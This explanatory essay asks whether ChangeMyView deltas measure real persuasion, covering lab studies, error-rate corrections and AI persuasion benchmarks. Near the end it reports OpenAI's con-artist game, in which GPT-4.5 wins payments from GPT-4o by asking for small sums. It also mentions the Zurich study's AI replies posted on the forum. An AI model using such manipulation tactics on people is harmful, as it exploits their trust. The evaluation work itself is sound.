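Researchers have often compared public and private answers to explain why people changed their attitudes. They attribute changes that persist in private to the arguments, and changes that disappear to social pressure. Wood argues that this method is unreliable, and some of the evidence she cites is quite strong.

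In experiments by Lundgren and Prislin, participants who wanted to make a good impression on a discussion partner chose to read arguments that supported the partner's apparent view, had thoughts that favoured it, and expressed attitudes close to it. These attitudes persisted when participants later answered privately, unlike the strategic moderation Cialdini described. Chen and colleagues also found that attitudes expressed to a partner persisted in private.

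The difference may be that Lundgren and Prislin's participants had read and thought about the issue. Someone waiting to hear a persuasive appeal can move to the middle of a scale without learning anything, and can move back just as easily. Someone who spends time reading one side's arguments to get on with a partner has a social motive, but may still be persuaded by them. Making a public statement may also change the speaker's beliefs, which makes a later private answer harder to interpret.

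People can also respond to an imagined audience. Wood describes an experiment in which Baldwin and Holmes asked women to think about two older relatives. The women later read sexually explicit material in what seemed to be an unrelated study, and reported not liking it much. The relatives were not there and would never see the answers, so the women were presumably responding to disapproval they imagined.

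Privacy has another limitation as a test of motive. *Distinguishing Intrapsychic From Interpersonal Motives in Psychological Theory and Research* warns that psychologists sometimes confuse people's wish to think well of themselves with their wish to get something from others. A person might report a change of mind so that strangers will admire them, or because they like to think of themselves as someone who listens to reason. Only the first motive needs an audience, so the second could still affect what people report on a confidential form.

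A public answer can be better than a private one. Wood cites Cowan and Hodge, who found that people give more careful and reasoned answers when a public setting makes them feel accountable. Lambert and colleagues found that attitudes guided people's thoughts and actions more in public than in private, and argued that people who expect a public discussion focus on their own attitudes and strengthen them. A poster who has to defend a view in front of strangers may therefore report it more accurately than someone answering a survey in private, but may also become harder to persuade.

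### What this means for ChangeMyView

None of these experiments took place on ChangeMyView, so we can only infer how their findings apply to the forum. Some of its features should make people more willing to admit they changed their minds, others should make them less willing, and several should affect true and false reports alike.

Pseudonyms should make honest admissions easier. A poster who concedes that they were wrong about immigration doesn't have to face colleagues who read it, if nobody knows whose account it is. Pseudonyms might also reduce false acknowledgements if people mainly fake a change for someone they expect to deal with again, since most posters will probably never meet their challengers. Regular users, however, have a reputation under their pseudonym and may run into the same people again.

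The forum's approval of changing one's mind encourages both true and false reports of persuasion, so its effect on accuracy depends on how many people were persuaded. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30 out of 100 posters change their view. Without the norm, 60% of those 30 say they changed their view, as do 10% of the other 70, which gives 18 true reports and 7 false ones. If the norm raises those rates to 80% and 20%, there are 24 true reports and 14 false ones. Posters report more of the real changes, but the share of reports that are true falls from 72% to 63%. This problem is likely to arise wherever most attempts at persuasion fail, because more people could then make a false report than a true one.

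A visible challenger probably matters most when the poster likes them. Forsyth's students went along with the friendly experimenter but not the rude one, even on unsigned forms. Posters who privately rate friendly and unfriendly replies could therefore report a change of view when they only feel goodwill toward the person who replied. Asking them again a month later, or asking about a related issue, would better test whether their views had changed.

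On ChangeMyView, a poster who awards a delta to acknowledge a changed view publicly contradicts what they wrote a few hours before, which probably discourages such admissions. The forum reduces this pressure by having posters invite disagreement from the start, so a poster who admits to being persuaded looks less inconsistent than a politician who admits the same after a debate.

Other readers could make a poster more or less willing to admit being persuaded. Some will admire a concession, while people who shared the original view may be disappointed by it. The pressure not to concede is probably strongest when the persuasive argument comes from a group that the poster dislikes or doesn't want to be associated with. The findings on minority influence suggest that posters would admit being persuaded by such a group less often even if nobody else could see the delta. Both deltas and confidential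 surveys may therefore understate how often unpopular people persuade others.

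## How a public statement can change the speaker's private view

Suppose a ChangeMyView poster thinks restaurants should abolish tipping. A waiter argues against this politely and at length, and the poster, still unconvinced, awards a delta as thanks. The forum requires an explanation, so the poster writes a few sentences about how much a good waiter would lose. A week later, the poster has come to believe those sentences. A survey at that point would seem to confirm the delta, even though it was false when the poster awarded it.

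When a public statement changes the speaker's private view, the report of being persuaded is partly a cause of the change that researchers take it to measure. Experiments from the 1990s count against the assumption, once held by many psychologists, that people who agree for social reasons go back to their own views in private, which would make such cases rare. It is less clear how a statement changes the speaker's mind, and the largest test of the best-known explanation partly contradicted it.

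### Three ways to accept influence

Kelman's *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (2006) summarises a model of social influence he developed fifty years earlier. Compliance is accepting influence to gain a reward or approval, or to avoid punishment or disapproval. Identification is accepting it to keep a relationship that matters to how one sees oneself, for example by adopting the views of someone one admires. Internalisation is accepting it because the new view fits one's own values.

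The poster might award a delta because they want the waiter's approval, because they see themselves as an ally of restaurant workers and feel that allies should agree with the workers, or because they care about low pay and now believe that tips raise it.

Kelman expected the three processes to differ in when people express the new view. People who comply express it only when the person who influenced them can find out. People who identify also express it in private, but only while they have the relationship in mind. People who internalise the view no longer depend on the other person for it, and they express it whenever the issue is relevant to the values involved.

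Kelman tested this in an experiment reported in 1958. Black college freshmen heard one of four recorded interviews about the Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation. One speaker seemed to control rewards and punishments, one was someone the students would want a connection with, one was credible, and one was none of these. The students then filled in three questionnaires: one under the speaker's surveillance, one with the speaker in mind but not watching, and one with neither. As Kelman predicted, the powerful speaker's influence depended on surveillance, the attractive speaker's influence depended on the students having the speaker in mind, and the credible speaker's influence depended on neither.

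The same design would work for deltas. A month later, a researcher could ask some posters about tipping while reminding them of the thread, and ask others in an apparently unrelated survey. If only the reminded posters still opposed abolishing tips, posters probably had not internalised the argument.

### Agreement that outlasts the audience

The older assumption was simpler than Kelman's model. According to Wood, researchers thought that people who want to be correct study a message and change their minds in a lasting way, while people who want to meet others' expectations think about it less and change only publicly and briefly. But Kelman (1953) had already noted in *Attitude Change as a Function of Response Restriction* that some people at first conform to a group's norms only outwardly and then gradually come to believe them.

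Two sets of experiments tested the assumption more directly. In *Getting at the Truth or Getting Along* (Chen and colleagues, 1996), participants expected to discuss an issue with a partner they believed was for or against it. Some were trying to be accurate and others to make a good impression. *Motivated Cognitive Processing and Attitude-Change* (Lundgren and Prislin, 1998) added people who were trying to defend their own position, and its first experiment had 63 participants in total.

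In Lundgren and Prislin's work, people who wanted to be accurate chose arguments from both sides and ended up with fairly neutral attitudes. Those who wanted to defend their position chose arguments that supported it and became more extreme. In both sets of experiments, the attitudes persisted in private, whatever the motive. Wood was most impressed that this held for people who had moved towards a partner's view to make a good impression, since the older theories predicted that they would move back.

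The sample was small, with 63 people divided among three motives, and a private answer after a laboratory session doesn't show that a belief will last for months. Some socially motivated shifts also don't persist. Cialdini's participants, for example, returned to their original positions. But the laboratory results do show that persistence alone doesn't prove someone was trying to be right.

### How a concession can become a belief

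A wish to please a partner can have lasting effects by encouraging one-sided reading. After the partner has gone, the arguments that come to mind are still mostly the partner's. Lundgren and Prislin found that the thoughts their participants reported accounted for at least part of the effect of motive on attitude. This is some evidence for that explanation, but people who had already decided to agree might also have produced more agreeable thoughts.

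People may also answer from memory of their own statement instead of going through the arguments again. Wood describes an extreme case in which Kassin and Kiechel falsely accused participants of a careless act while typing. Participants who had been typing fast, and so couldn't be sure they were innocent, accepted a witness's false report and confessed. More than half later told someone that they had done it, and more than a third invented details. The witness may have convinced them before they confessed, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the confession, but it does suggest that uncertainty matters. A poster who is sure that a delta was only polite will probably remember it that way, but one who was never quite sure might later take it as evidence of having changed their mind.

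Repeating someone else's position seems to do little on its own to change the speaker's view. Kelman argued in 1953 that saying "I think capital punishment should be abolished" changes the speaker's attitude only if the speaker also has supporting thoughts, such as reasons for it. If the speaker silently objects or feels resentful, the statement could make change less likely.

His experiment involved 246 seventh-grade pupils in New Haven, Connecticut, most of whom were expected to prefer superhero comics to jungle stories. A visiting speaker told them that jungle stories were better reading for younger children, and the pupils then wrote short essays giving their own views. Some classes were told that everyone who agreed with the speaker would get a reward, others were told that only a few of those who agreed would get one, and a control group was offered nothing. Several days later, a different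 adult, who did not mention the speaker or the essays, asked the pupils to rate both kinds of comic.

Pupils who were certain of a reward agreed with the speaker most often in their essays, but those with only a small chance of one changed their attitudes most. Pupils in the second group showed this larger change even when their essays disagreed with the speaker, so writing the approved answer can't explain all of it. Kelman suggests that weaker pressure left pupils more room for thoughts that supported the speaker's view.

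ChangeMyView resembles the weaker condition. Posters who concede may gain some admiration but no prize, and the forum asks them to explain how and why their view changed. Posters who award a delta insincerely and invent an explanation produce the kind of supporting thoughts that could then change their view.

### Reducing inconsistency, and the replication

Cognitive dissonance theory offers another explanation, which is that a poster who publicly contradicts their own view might change that view to relieve the discomfort. When students write an essay against their own opinion, most versions of the theory predict that mainly those who felt free to refuse will change their opinion, because the others can blame the experimenter for what they wrote.

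*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, run in 39 laboratories, asked most of its participants to argue for higher tuition fees at their own university. They had up to five minutes to type three short paragraphs, which they believed a university committee would read. Most had rated the policy at least a week earlier.

| Essay | Felt free to refuse (1–9) | Support for the policy afterwards (1–9) | Average change in support | Felt conflicted while writing (1–5) |
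|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against own view, free choice stressed | 6.50 | 2.60 | +1.00 | 2.61 |
| Against own view, little choice | 4.44 | 2.66 | +0.97 | 2.66 |
| Neutral topic, free choice stressed | 6.91 | 2.14 | +0.47 | 1.89 |

The instructions did change how free students felt. In the 1983 experiment that the laboratories used as their model, which had ten students in each condition, free choice made a difference of 2.4 standard deviations to attitudes. In the replication, the difference was −0.03 standard deviations.

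Students who argued for the policy ended up about a quarter of a standard deviation more favourable than those who wrote on a neutral topic. Support also rose by nearly half a point among the students with the neutral topic, so about half of the apparent change in the other groups did not come from arguing for the policy. The average student began near the bottom of the scale, so ratings had little room to fall.

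It is unclear whether dissonance caused the rest. Students who argued against their own view felt more uncomfortable and conflicted, as the theory predicts. But when the experimenters had stressed that students were free to choose, those who felt worst ended up less favourable to the policy, and the researchers found no sign that discomfort produced the change. They warn that they didn't design the study to test this.

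A simpler possibility is self-persuasion, in which people spend a few minutes looking for reasons to raise fees and find some they think are good. The researchers could not rule this out, nor could they rule out that some students reported a milder attitude only to look consistent, as participants in some bogus pipeline experiments seem to have done.

Defenders of the theory tried to explain why the replication found no effect of choice. *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control* (2024) reanalyses the data, comparing students by how free they said they felt instead of by the instructions they received. Students who wrote against their own view moved towards the essay's position only if they reported high freedom of choice. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, who had helped to run the replication, replied in *When Replication Fails* (2024) that this is only a correlation. Students with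 strong opinions may both resent writing such an essay and be hard to persuade, which would produce the same pattern even if freedom had no effect.

Another objection was that students in the low-choice condition rated their freedom near the middle of the scale, so perhaps they did not feel constrained enough. Sleegers and colleagues found nine earlier studies in which low-choice participants had felt even freer, yet the researchers still interpreted the results as support for the theory. They also reviewed 104 earlier experiments of this kind. The median number of people per condition was 13.5, and none of the experiments was preregistered, meaning that no researchers had publicly committed to an analysis in advance. Sleegers and colleagues don't claim to have disproved dissonance theory, but the earlier evidence for the role of choice now looks weak.

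Wood reported in 2000 that public statements made with little choice or for a large reward do not change private attitudes. If so, an insincere delta given under pressure would leave the poster's view unchanged. The replication casts doubt on the claim about choice. A poster who feels pressured into conceding might be persuaded by writing the explanation just as much as one who concedes freely.

By contrast, Kelman's pupils changed their attitudes less under stronger pressure. He used large differences in reward and measured attitudes days later in a different setting, whereas the replication used a reminder that participation was voluntary and measured attitudes immediately. The replication therefore provides little evidence about whether the effect of an essay lasts or what stronger pressure would do.

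### Answering to others

Cowan and Hodge found that an audience can make people think harder before they answer, and Lambert and colleagues argued that it can strengthen people's existing views before a discussion. Wood uses these findings to challenge the common assumption that private answers are more trustworthy than public ones when the two differ.

These effects could pull a ChangeMyView poster in opposite directions. Careful thought might reveal a weakness in the poster's view, but preparing to defend the view could make the weakness harder to accept. If preparation mostly hardens opinions, posters would award fewer deltas, but each one would be better evidence of a persuasive argument, because the poster held the view more firmly.

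Careful reasoning can still be one-sided. Lundgren and Prislin's participants adjusted their reading to suit a partner whose opinion they thought they knew, and posters on ChangeMyView know what their challengers think. An audience probably improves an answer most when people can't tell which answer it wants to hear. ChangeMyView partly meets this condition because its readers hold many opinions, but posters know that its users admire people who change their minds.

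Suppose the tipping poster awards a delta with a thoughtful paragraph of explanation, then ticks "no change" on a confidential survey. The poster might have awarded the delta out of politeness, or might have answered the survey carelessly. The poster may have spent twenty minutes on the explanation and five seconds on the survey, so the survey answer isn't necessarily more accurate just because it was private.

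### What a matching private answer can show

If the poster instead reports the same change privately a month later, the delta probably wasn't just for show, or at least isn't anymore. But the waiter's argument may not have changed the poster's mind. The poster may have liked the waiter and read only arguments on the waiter's side, may have become convinced while writing the explanation, or may simply remember having conceded. Follow-up surveys have the same problem when participants conceded points to a chatbot during the conversation.

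Often the argument and the concession will both have contributed to the change of view. Kelman (1980), in *The Role of Action in Attitude Change*, argues that important changes of attitude happen in the context of action, especially action that is public, hard to reverse and committing. People sometimes act while an attitude is still changing, and trying out the new attitude helps to settle it. A half-persuaded poster might use a delta in this way.

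Kelman's main example shows how hard it is to separate the two causes. When President Sadat of Egypt visited Jerusalem in 1977, Israelis lined the streets and waved Egyptian flags. The share of the Israeli public who believed that Egypt really wanted peace rose from about 40% to 90%, though it later slipped as negotiations ran into trouble. Kelman thought that taking part in the welcome had strengthened the change. But the visit was strong evidence that Egypt wanted peace, and everyone who celebrated it had seen that evidence. Deltas raise the same problem, because everyone who awards one for a reply has presumably read the reply.

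Comparing posters who awarded deltas with posters who didn't would not solve this, because people who were persuaded are more likely to award one. Researchers would need to show the same replies to two randomly chosen groups, let only one respond in public, and later ask both for their views in private. If the group that could respond had changed its views more, the opportunity to respond must have had an effect beyond that of the argument. A third group could write the same kind of explanation in a note that nobody else would read, which would show whether the effect depended on having an audience or came from the writing alone.

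## When reporting bias changes a ranking of persuaders

Suppose two people each reply to 1,000 similar ChangeMyView posts, and one earns more deltas. That person may still have changed fewer minds if posters found them easier to concede to. Simple algebra shows how large the difference in reporting must be for this to happen.

### From persuasion rate to delta rate

Let p be the true persuasion rate, the share of replies that change the poster's view. Persuaded posters award a delta at the admission rate, s, and unpersuaded posters at the false acknowledgement rate, f. Adding the deltas from the two groups gives the delta rate, r:

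r = s·p + f·(1 − p) = f + (s − f)·p

If two persuaders have true rates p₁ and p₂ but the same s and f, their delta rates differ by

r₁ − r₂ = (s − f)·(p₁ − p₂)

So if s is greater than f, the better persuader earns more deltas, but the gap between the delta rates is smaller than the true gap because s − f is less than one unless posters report perfectly. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) derive the same result for people or models grading a language model's answers. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* describes the same problem in clinical trials, where errors in classifying who responded to a treatment make it look less effective than it is, provided the errors are equally common in the treated and untreated groups.

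Some evidence suggests that s exceeds f on the forum. Petruzzellis, Bonchi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relation between Opinion Change and Information Consumption on Reddit*, found that posters who awarded deltas were more likely to join or leave certain political communities afterwards. We would not expect this if deltas were unrelated to changes of mind, although restless people might both award more deltas and join and leave communities more often.

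The table applies the formula to four imaginary persuaders. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Persuader | p | s | f | Deltas from persuaded posters, per 1,000 replies | Deltas from unpersuaded posters, per 1,000 replies | Delta rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 50% | 2% | 100 | 16 | 11.6% |
| B | 15% | 50% | 2% | 75 | 17 | 9.2% |
| Blunt | 20% | 40% | 1% | 80 | 8 | 8.8% |
| Courteous | 15% | 70% | 5% | 105 | 42.5 | 14.75% |

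Posters treat A and B alike, so A correctly ranks ahead. The true gap of 5 percentage points shrinks to 2.4 (5 × 0.48).

The blunt and courteous persuaders have the same true rates as A and B, but their ranking by deltas is reversed. The courteous one changes a quarter fewer minds but earns two thirds more deltas. Most of the extra deltas, about 34, come from unpersuaded posters. The other 25 come from persuaded posters, who are more willing to admit to the courteous persuader that they changed their minds.

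Smaller differences in reporting would also reverse the ranking. B would overtake A if B's admission rate alone rose from 50% to just over 66%, or if its false acknowledgement rate alone rose from 2% to just under 5%. The false acknowledgement rate needs a smaller rise because it applies to the 850 posters B fails to persuade, while the admission rate applies to the 150 it persuades. When persuasion is rare, a ranking is therefore more sensitive to false acknowledgements than to unreported changes.

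Nobody has measured s and f for blunt and courteous replies on ChangeMyView, so we don't know whether this reversal happens there. It is at least plausible, given the laboratory evidence that people go along with a friendly experimenter but not a rude one.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real reversal in a different setting. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions with known answers, and a third language model, Mistral Large, judged whether each answer was correct. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge's marks put it 12.7 points behind. The judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma (the equivalent of s − f was 0.09) than for Qwen (0.38).

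### Correcting the delta rate

Someone who knows s and f can solve the formula for the true rate:

p = (r − f) / (s − f)

Epidemiologists use this correction for imperfect diagnostic tests, where s is the test's sensitivity, the share of infected people who test positive, and 1 − f is its specificity, the share of uninfected people who test negative. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) showed that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and gave the correction. For the blunt persuader, the correction gives (0.088 − 0.01) / 0.39, or 20%, and for the courteous one (0.1475 − 0.05) / 0.65, or 15%, which restores the correct ranking.

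This correction works only if it uses separate error rates for each persuader. Suppose a researcher averages the two persuaders' error rates and uses s = 0.55 and f = 0.03 for both. The corrected rates are then about 11% for the blunt persuader and 23% for the courteous one, so the courteous persuader's false lead grows from about 6 points to about 11. Dividing both rates by the same s − f widens the gap between them, even when the wrong persuader is ahead. The same thing happened to Fiedler when correcting both models with one shared set of error rates increased Gemma's apparent deficit from 12.7 points to 33.0. Separate error rates reduced the deficit to 0.2 points, but the uncertainty interval ran from 63.5 points behind to 52.8 ahead.

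The interval is so wide because s − f was close to zero for Gemma. If s − f is 0.48, a one-point error in the delta rate moves the corrected rate by about two points. If s is 10% and f is 5%, the same error moves it by twenty points. When s equals f, the delta rate is the same however many people are persuaded, and the formula divides by zero. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) warns that small errors become large even when s − f is about 0.44, slightly below the value for A and B.

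### What a validation sample would need

To estimate s and f, researchers need a measure of whether a poster's view changed that doesn't depend on the delta. They could ask posters to rate their view privately before and after reading replies, and decide in advance how large a shift counts as persuasion. The share of posters with such a shift who awarded a delta would estimate s, and the share of the others who awarded one would estimate f. Showing each poster only one reply would help, because with several replies, one could cause the shift and another could earn the delta.

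The sample has to include posters who awarded no delta, because a survey of awarders alone can estimate what share of deltas are genuine but not how many persuaded people never awarded one. The share estimated for one persuader also would not apply to another. With the same s and f, 86% of A's deltas are genuine and 82% of B's, because B persuades fewer people.

Overall accuracy is also a poor guide to how good the measure is. If a persuader succeeds 20% of the time, deltas would classify 80% of its replies correctly even if nobody ever awarded one. Collot and colleagues compare two judges that looked for rule violations, which occurred in 8.3% of responses. One judge was 90% accurate and the other 85%, but the less accurate judge preserved 61% of the true difference between models, while the other preserved 49%.

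Validation samples also need to be large. Suppose researchers score 1,000 replies each by A and B and privately survey 500 posters for each. The corrected estimate for A would be 20%, plus or minus about 6 points, and A's estimated lead over B would be 5 points, plus or minus more than 8. These margins come from the variance formula in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026). Even a study this large could therefore fail to show which is better.

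When the validation sample is small, the correction can produce impossible results, such as a negative rate. Edwards and colleagues apply it to a study in which 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. The corrected rate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The reduction depends on a single false positive among the 32 uninfected people in the validation data, and a second would have made the estimate negative. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a language model to check whether recommended titles were in a catalogue. For one dataset, the estimate of specificity came from three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

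The HIV study could compare a rapid test with a more reliable laboratory test, but persuasion has no comparably reliable measure. Private ratings also contain errors, and a poster who won't admit to agreeing with a disliked group may hide a change of mind in both the public report and the private rating. The validation sample will then count that poster as unpersuaded, so the estimate of s will be too high and the corrected persuasion rate too low.

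### What different claims require

How much anyone needs to know about s and f depends on what they want the delta rate to support.

Estimating an absolute rate, such as "this model persuades 20% of posters", requires values for both s and f. Without them, even the direction of the error is uncertain. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that an uncorrected score overstates low true rates and understates high ones. For deltas, the crossover is at a true rate of p = f / (1 − s + f). This is 3.8% for A and B, whose true rates are higher, so their delta rates are too low. For the courteous persuader it is 14.3%, close to the true rate of 15%, so unreported changes and false acknowledgements almost cancel out. Deltas therefore give a conservative picture of persuasion, as *Change My View?* claims, only when the true rate is above the crossover.

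If no validation sample exists, a researcher can try a range of plausible values for the admission rate and the false acknowledgement rate. With a delta rate of 11.6%, an admission rate between 40% and 80% and a false acknowledgement rate between zero and 5% would imply a true persuasion rate between 9% and 29%. As long as the admission rate exceeds the false acknowledgement rate, the delta rate must lie between them, so the false acknowledgement rate can't be higher than 11.6%.

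When reports of persuasion are rare, even a small rate of false acknowledgements can greatly change the estimated persuasion rate. Monti, Aiello and colleagues (2022), in *The language of opinion change on social media*, counted 38,165 comments with deltas among about 3.7 million on social and political posts, or 1.0%. If s were 50% and there were no false acknowledgements, the persuasion rate would be 2%. If f, the rate of false acknowledgements, were 0.5%, the persuasion rate would be only 1%. Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, found the same problem in a California survey of coronavirus antibodies. Fifty of 3,330 people tested positive, and the test had given two false positives in 401 samples known to be negative. After they allowed for uncertainty about the test's error rates, the share of people with antibodies could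 have been anything from zero to 1.8%.

Researchers can rank persuaders without knowing s and f if both rates are the same for every persuader and s is greater than f. The ranking will also be correct if the rates differ a little but the true gap is large, or if they differ in the better persuader's favour, which exaggerates the gap. When persuaders are nearly equal, a difference in error rates too small to detect can still change the ranking. On maths questions, Fiedler found no clear difference in how well the judge assessed two models whose true accuracy was almost equal. The raw marks still put Gemma behind by 4.6 points, and applying the same correction to both models increased the gap to 8.9 points.

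A change in the delta rate can be read as a change in persuasion only if s and f stay constant over time. If the forum grew friendlier to concessions and s rose from 50% to 60%, A's delta rate would rise from 11.6% to 13.6%, and A would seem to have become more persuasive even if A's persuasion rate had stayed at 20%. *From case counts to probability sampling*, a simulation of pandemic surveillance, applies the correction to weekly test results, provided that the test's characteristics stay constant.

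Lee and colleagues argue that a correction based on one validation sample remains valid when the true rate later changes, as long as the error rates stay the same. *Causal Judge Evaluation* confirmed this in an experiment where the average bias stayed below 0.7 points. The paper's own method, which needs less data but assumes a similar mix of cases, was off by up to 14 points when the mix changed. For persuasion, constant error rates over several years are a strong assumption, because a forum's rules and regular users change, and posters who begin to suspect that a machine wrote a reply may become less willing to concede to it.

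Equal error rates are especially hard to assume when a ranking compares humans with models. A model may be more consistently polite than human commenters and write longer replies. Posters who know they are talking to a machine may feel less embarrassed about conceding, or see less reason to thank it. Collot and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their own analysis, which is that judges sometimes favour answers from related models. A convincing comparison would need separate estimates of s and f for human and model replies, with both sets of replies answering similar posts and counted under the same rules.

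People often express such comparisons as a ratio. The ratio of delta rates equals the ratio of true persuasion rates if f is zero and s is the same for both persuaders. If f is above zero and both persuaders have the same error rates, false acknowledgements pull the ratio towards one. For example, A persuades 1.33 times as many posters as B but earns only 1.26 times as many deltas.

### Misreporting and selection

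The correction adjusts for posters who misreport their views. It can't adjust for posts or replies that researchers exclude, because excluding them changes the population that p describes.

The Zurich team commented on 1,061 posts for *Can AI Change Your View?* but discarded those that were later deleted, leaving 478. Even if we knew s and f exactly, we could calculate the persuasion rate only for the remaining posts. Monti and colleagues also analysed only posts whose text was still available, because their program for identifying political topics worked less well when the author had removed the text. Such exclusions can distort a comparison if one persuader's replies lead more posters to delete their posts. For example, if a persuader annoyed unconvinced posters into deleting their posts, fewer of its failures would be counted.

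Leaving out unanswered replies can reverse a ranking even when everyone reports honestly. Suppose persuader C writes 100 replies, gets answers to 50 and persuades 10 posters. Persuader D also writes 100, gets answers to 20 and persuades 6. Every persuaded poster answers and awards a delta, and nobody else awards one. C persuades 10% of posters and D 6%, but among answered replies the rates are 20% and 30%. Since s is one and f is zero, the formula leaves all these rates unchanged. Both pairs are correct, but the second measures persuasion only among posters who answered, so it doesn't count the 80 replies from D that drew no answer.

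A persuaded poster who leaves without answering also counts as misreporting if the unanswered reply stays in the dataset, which lowers the admission rate. Dropping unanswered replies excludes that poster and raises the rate. If A persuades 200 posters, of whom 100 award deltas and 60 never answer, the admission rate is 50% with the silent posters included and 71% without them. A validation sample therefore has to follow the same exclusion rules as the score it corrects.

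Researchers can sometimes correct for selection bias in other ways. In the HIV study, 19 of the 244 pregnant women refused the test, and they tended to be younger and more educated than the rest. Edwards and colleagues gave more weight to tested women who resembled those who refused, then applied the correction, and the estimate rose from 2.4% to 2.5%. A similar method could give more weight to surviving posts that resemble deleted ones in topic or length. This method would fail if people deleted their posts because of how the argument went, since topic and length can't capture that. Gelman and Carpenter caution that removing selection bias from a sample of volunteers requires strong assumptions, whatever the adjustment.

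Avoiding the loss is safer. Researchers who post the replies themselves know which posts they answered, so they can record each delta as it appears and keep counting posts that later disappear. They would still have to decide how to treat posters who deleted a post before they had time to award a delta.

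## Benchmarks built on ChangeMyView

OpenAI and the University of Zurich team both compared AI-written replies to ChangeMyView posts with human ones, and both found that the AI replies did better than most human replies. OpenAI had outside evaluators grade its replies, while the Zurich team posted theirs on the forum, where the people who held the views could award deltas. So only the Zurich results are reports of being persuaded, but the human replies they use for comparison are a poor match for the AI replies.

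### OpenAI's evaluation

OpenAI (2024) describes its test in the system card for o1, a safety report published with the model. The card's example post argues that guests should take their shoes off by default, because shoes carry dirt and hosts find it awkward to ask. OpenAI collected posts like this, along with existing human replies that it calls "persuasive", and prompted its models to write their own replies. In 3,000 evaluations, human evaluators read a post with either a human or an AI reply and graded the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5, using a rubric written for the test.

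A model's score is the probability that a randomly chosen reply from the model gets a higher grade than a randomly chosen human reply. OpenAI calls this the model's percentile relative to humans.

The person who wrote the post about shoes never saw o1's reply, so they couldn't report being persuaded by it. Third-party evaluators grade the reply instead, which avoids some of the problems with deltas. An evaluator has no earlier post to contradict and no challenger to thank, so embarrassment and gratitude should matter less. But an evaluator may already have preferred to keep their shoes on, and a high grade from that person is weak evidence that the reply would persuade someone who disagrees. Work by Musi and colleagues on concessions suggests that replies can also sound persuasive without persuading.

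The percentile also doesn't measure how much better the model's replies are. If every model reply got a 2 and every human reply a 1, the model would be at the 100th percentile with replies that nobody found very persuasive. Ties matter too, because there are only five grades. If a model and the human writers each received every grade equally often, they would tie a fifth of the time, and the model would get the higher grade in only 40% of comparisons, even though it was as good as they were. Counting each tie as half a win would give 50%, but OpenAI doesn't explain how it treats ties.

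### Which human replies?

Ars Technica's *OpenAI says its models are more persuasive than 82 percent of Reddit users* says the comparison was with "random humans". OpenAI's own description mentions both persuasive human replies and a randomly selected human reply. The two descriptions are compatible if OpenAI first chose a set of persuasive replies and then drew from it at random. OpenAI explains what a delta is just before describing the replies, which suggests that it used deltas to select them, but it never says so. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Tests Its AI's Persuasiveness By Comparing It to Reddit Posts* (2025), the company had no plans to release the evaluation, so outsiders can't easily check how the replies were chosen.

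The meaning of the percentile could depend on which human comments OpenAI used for comparison. The Zurich team found that about 3% of human comments made directly on a post earned a delta. If OpenAI used only comments that earned deltas, and if the evaluators' grades matched deltas perfectly, a model at the 85th percentile would do worse than only about 0.5% of all comments made directly on a post (15% of 3%). If OpenAI used ordinary comments, the model would do worse than 15% of them.

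In practice the grades can't match deltas perfectly. If the evaluators couldn't tell winning replies from losing ones, both sets of human replies would get the same grades, and it wouldn't matter which set the model's replies were compared with. OpenAI could have tested this by having the evaluators grade some losing replies as well. Without that comparison, a high percentile shows little more than that evaluators preferred the model's replies to some set of human ones.

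### The scores

The published scores are mainly of historical interest because the models are old. In the September 2024 version of the card, OpenAI reported 50.2% for GPT-3.5, 78.1% for GPT-4o, and 75.7% and 81.8% for two versions of o1-preview. By December it reported scores of roughly 80 to 90% for GPT-4o and all the o1 models, and OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* gives the same range. None of these models scored above 95%, the level OpenAI called "clear superhuman performance".

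Ars Technica later reported that GPT-3.5 was at the 38th percentile, o1-mini at the 77th and o1 in the high 80s. GPT-3.5 had fallen 12 points since the September figures, while o1-mini had risen at least 7 from its earlier 68 to 70%. A harder set of human replies would have lowered both scores, so that alone can't explain the changes. OpenAI warned in December that results might differ slightly because it had used newer versions of GPT-4o and o1-preview, but that doesn't explain the change in GPT-3.5's score. Perhaps the evaluators or the rubric also changed. In both sets of results, GPT-3.5 did no better than the human replies and the later models clearly did better, but differences of a few points between models don't mean much.

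In September, OpenAI took some reassurance from a second test, in which people compared short political messages from two models and picked the more persuasive one. The two tests ranked the models in nearly the same order. But the second test's results also varied. A version of o1 won 47.1% of comparisons with GPT-4o in the December card and 53.3% in the o3-mini card. Both tests also use third-party ratings, so they could agree because outside raters are impressed by the same features of a text.

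### Why OpenAI stopped using the test

OpenAI's *deep research system card* seems to have been the last to include the ChangeMyView test. Deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, also scored between 80 and 90%. OpenAI nevertheless thought it badly suited to mass persuasion, because it was slow, needed a lot of computing power and wrote at length. The company was also reconsidering how to assess persuasion. Grading a single reply does not measure how people personalise, distribute and repeat content, though real influence depends on all three. It also does not measure the effects of repeated exposure or emotional reliance, which the influence operations OpenAI had detected often used.

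In its GPT-4.5 system card, OpenAI (2025) dropped the ChangeMyView test and kept two games in which the target is another language model. In one, the tested model plays a con artist trying to get money from GPT-4o, which has an imaginary $100. GPT-4.5 received a payment in 57% of conversations, more than any other model, often by asking for only two or three dollars. Deep research received payments less often but took the largest share of the available money. These games measure what the target does rather than what it reports about itself, but GPT-4o's willingness to give away imaginary money is poor evidence of how people would respond.

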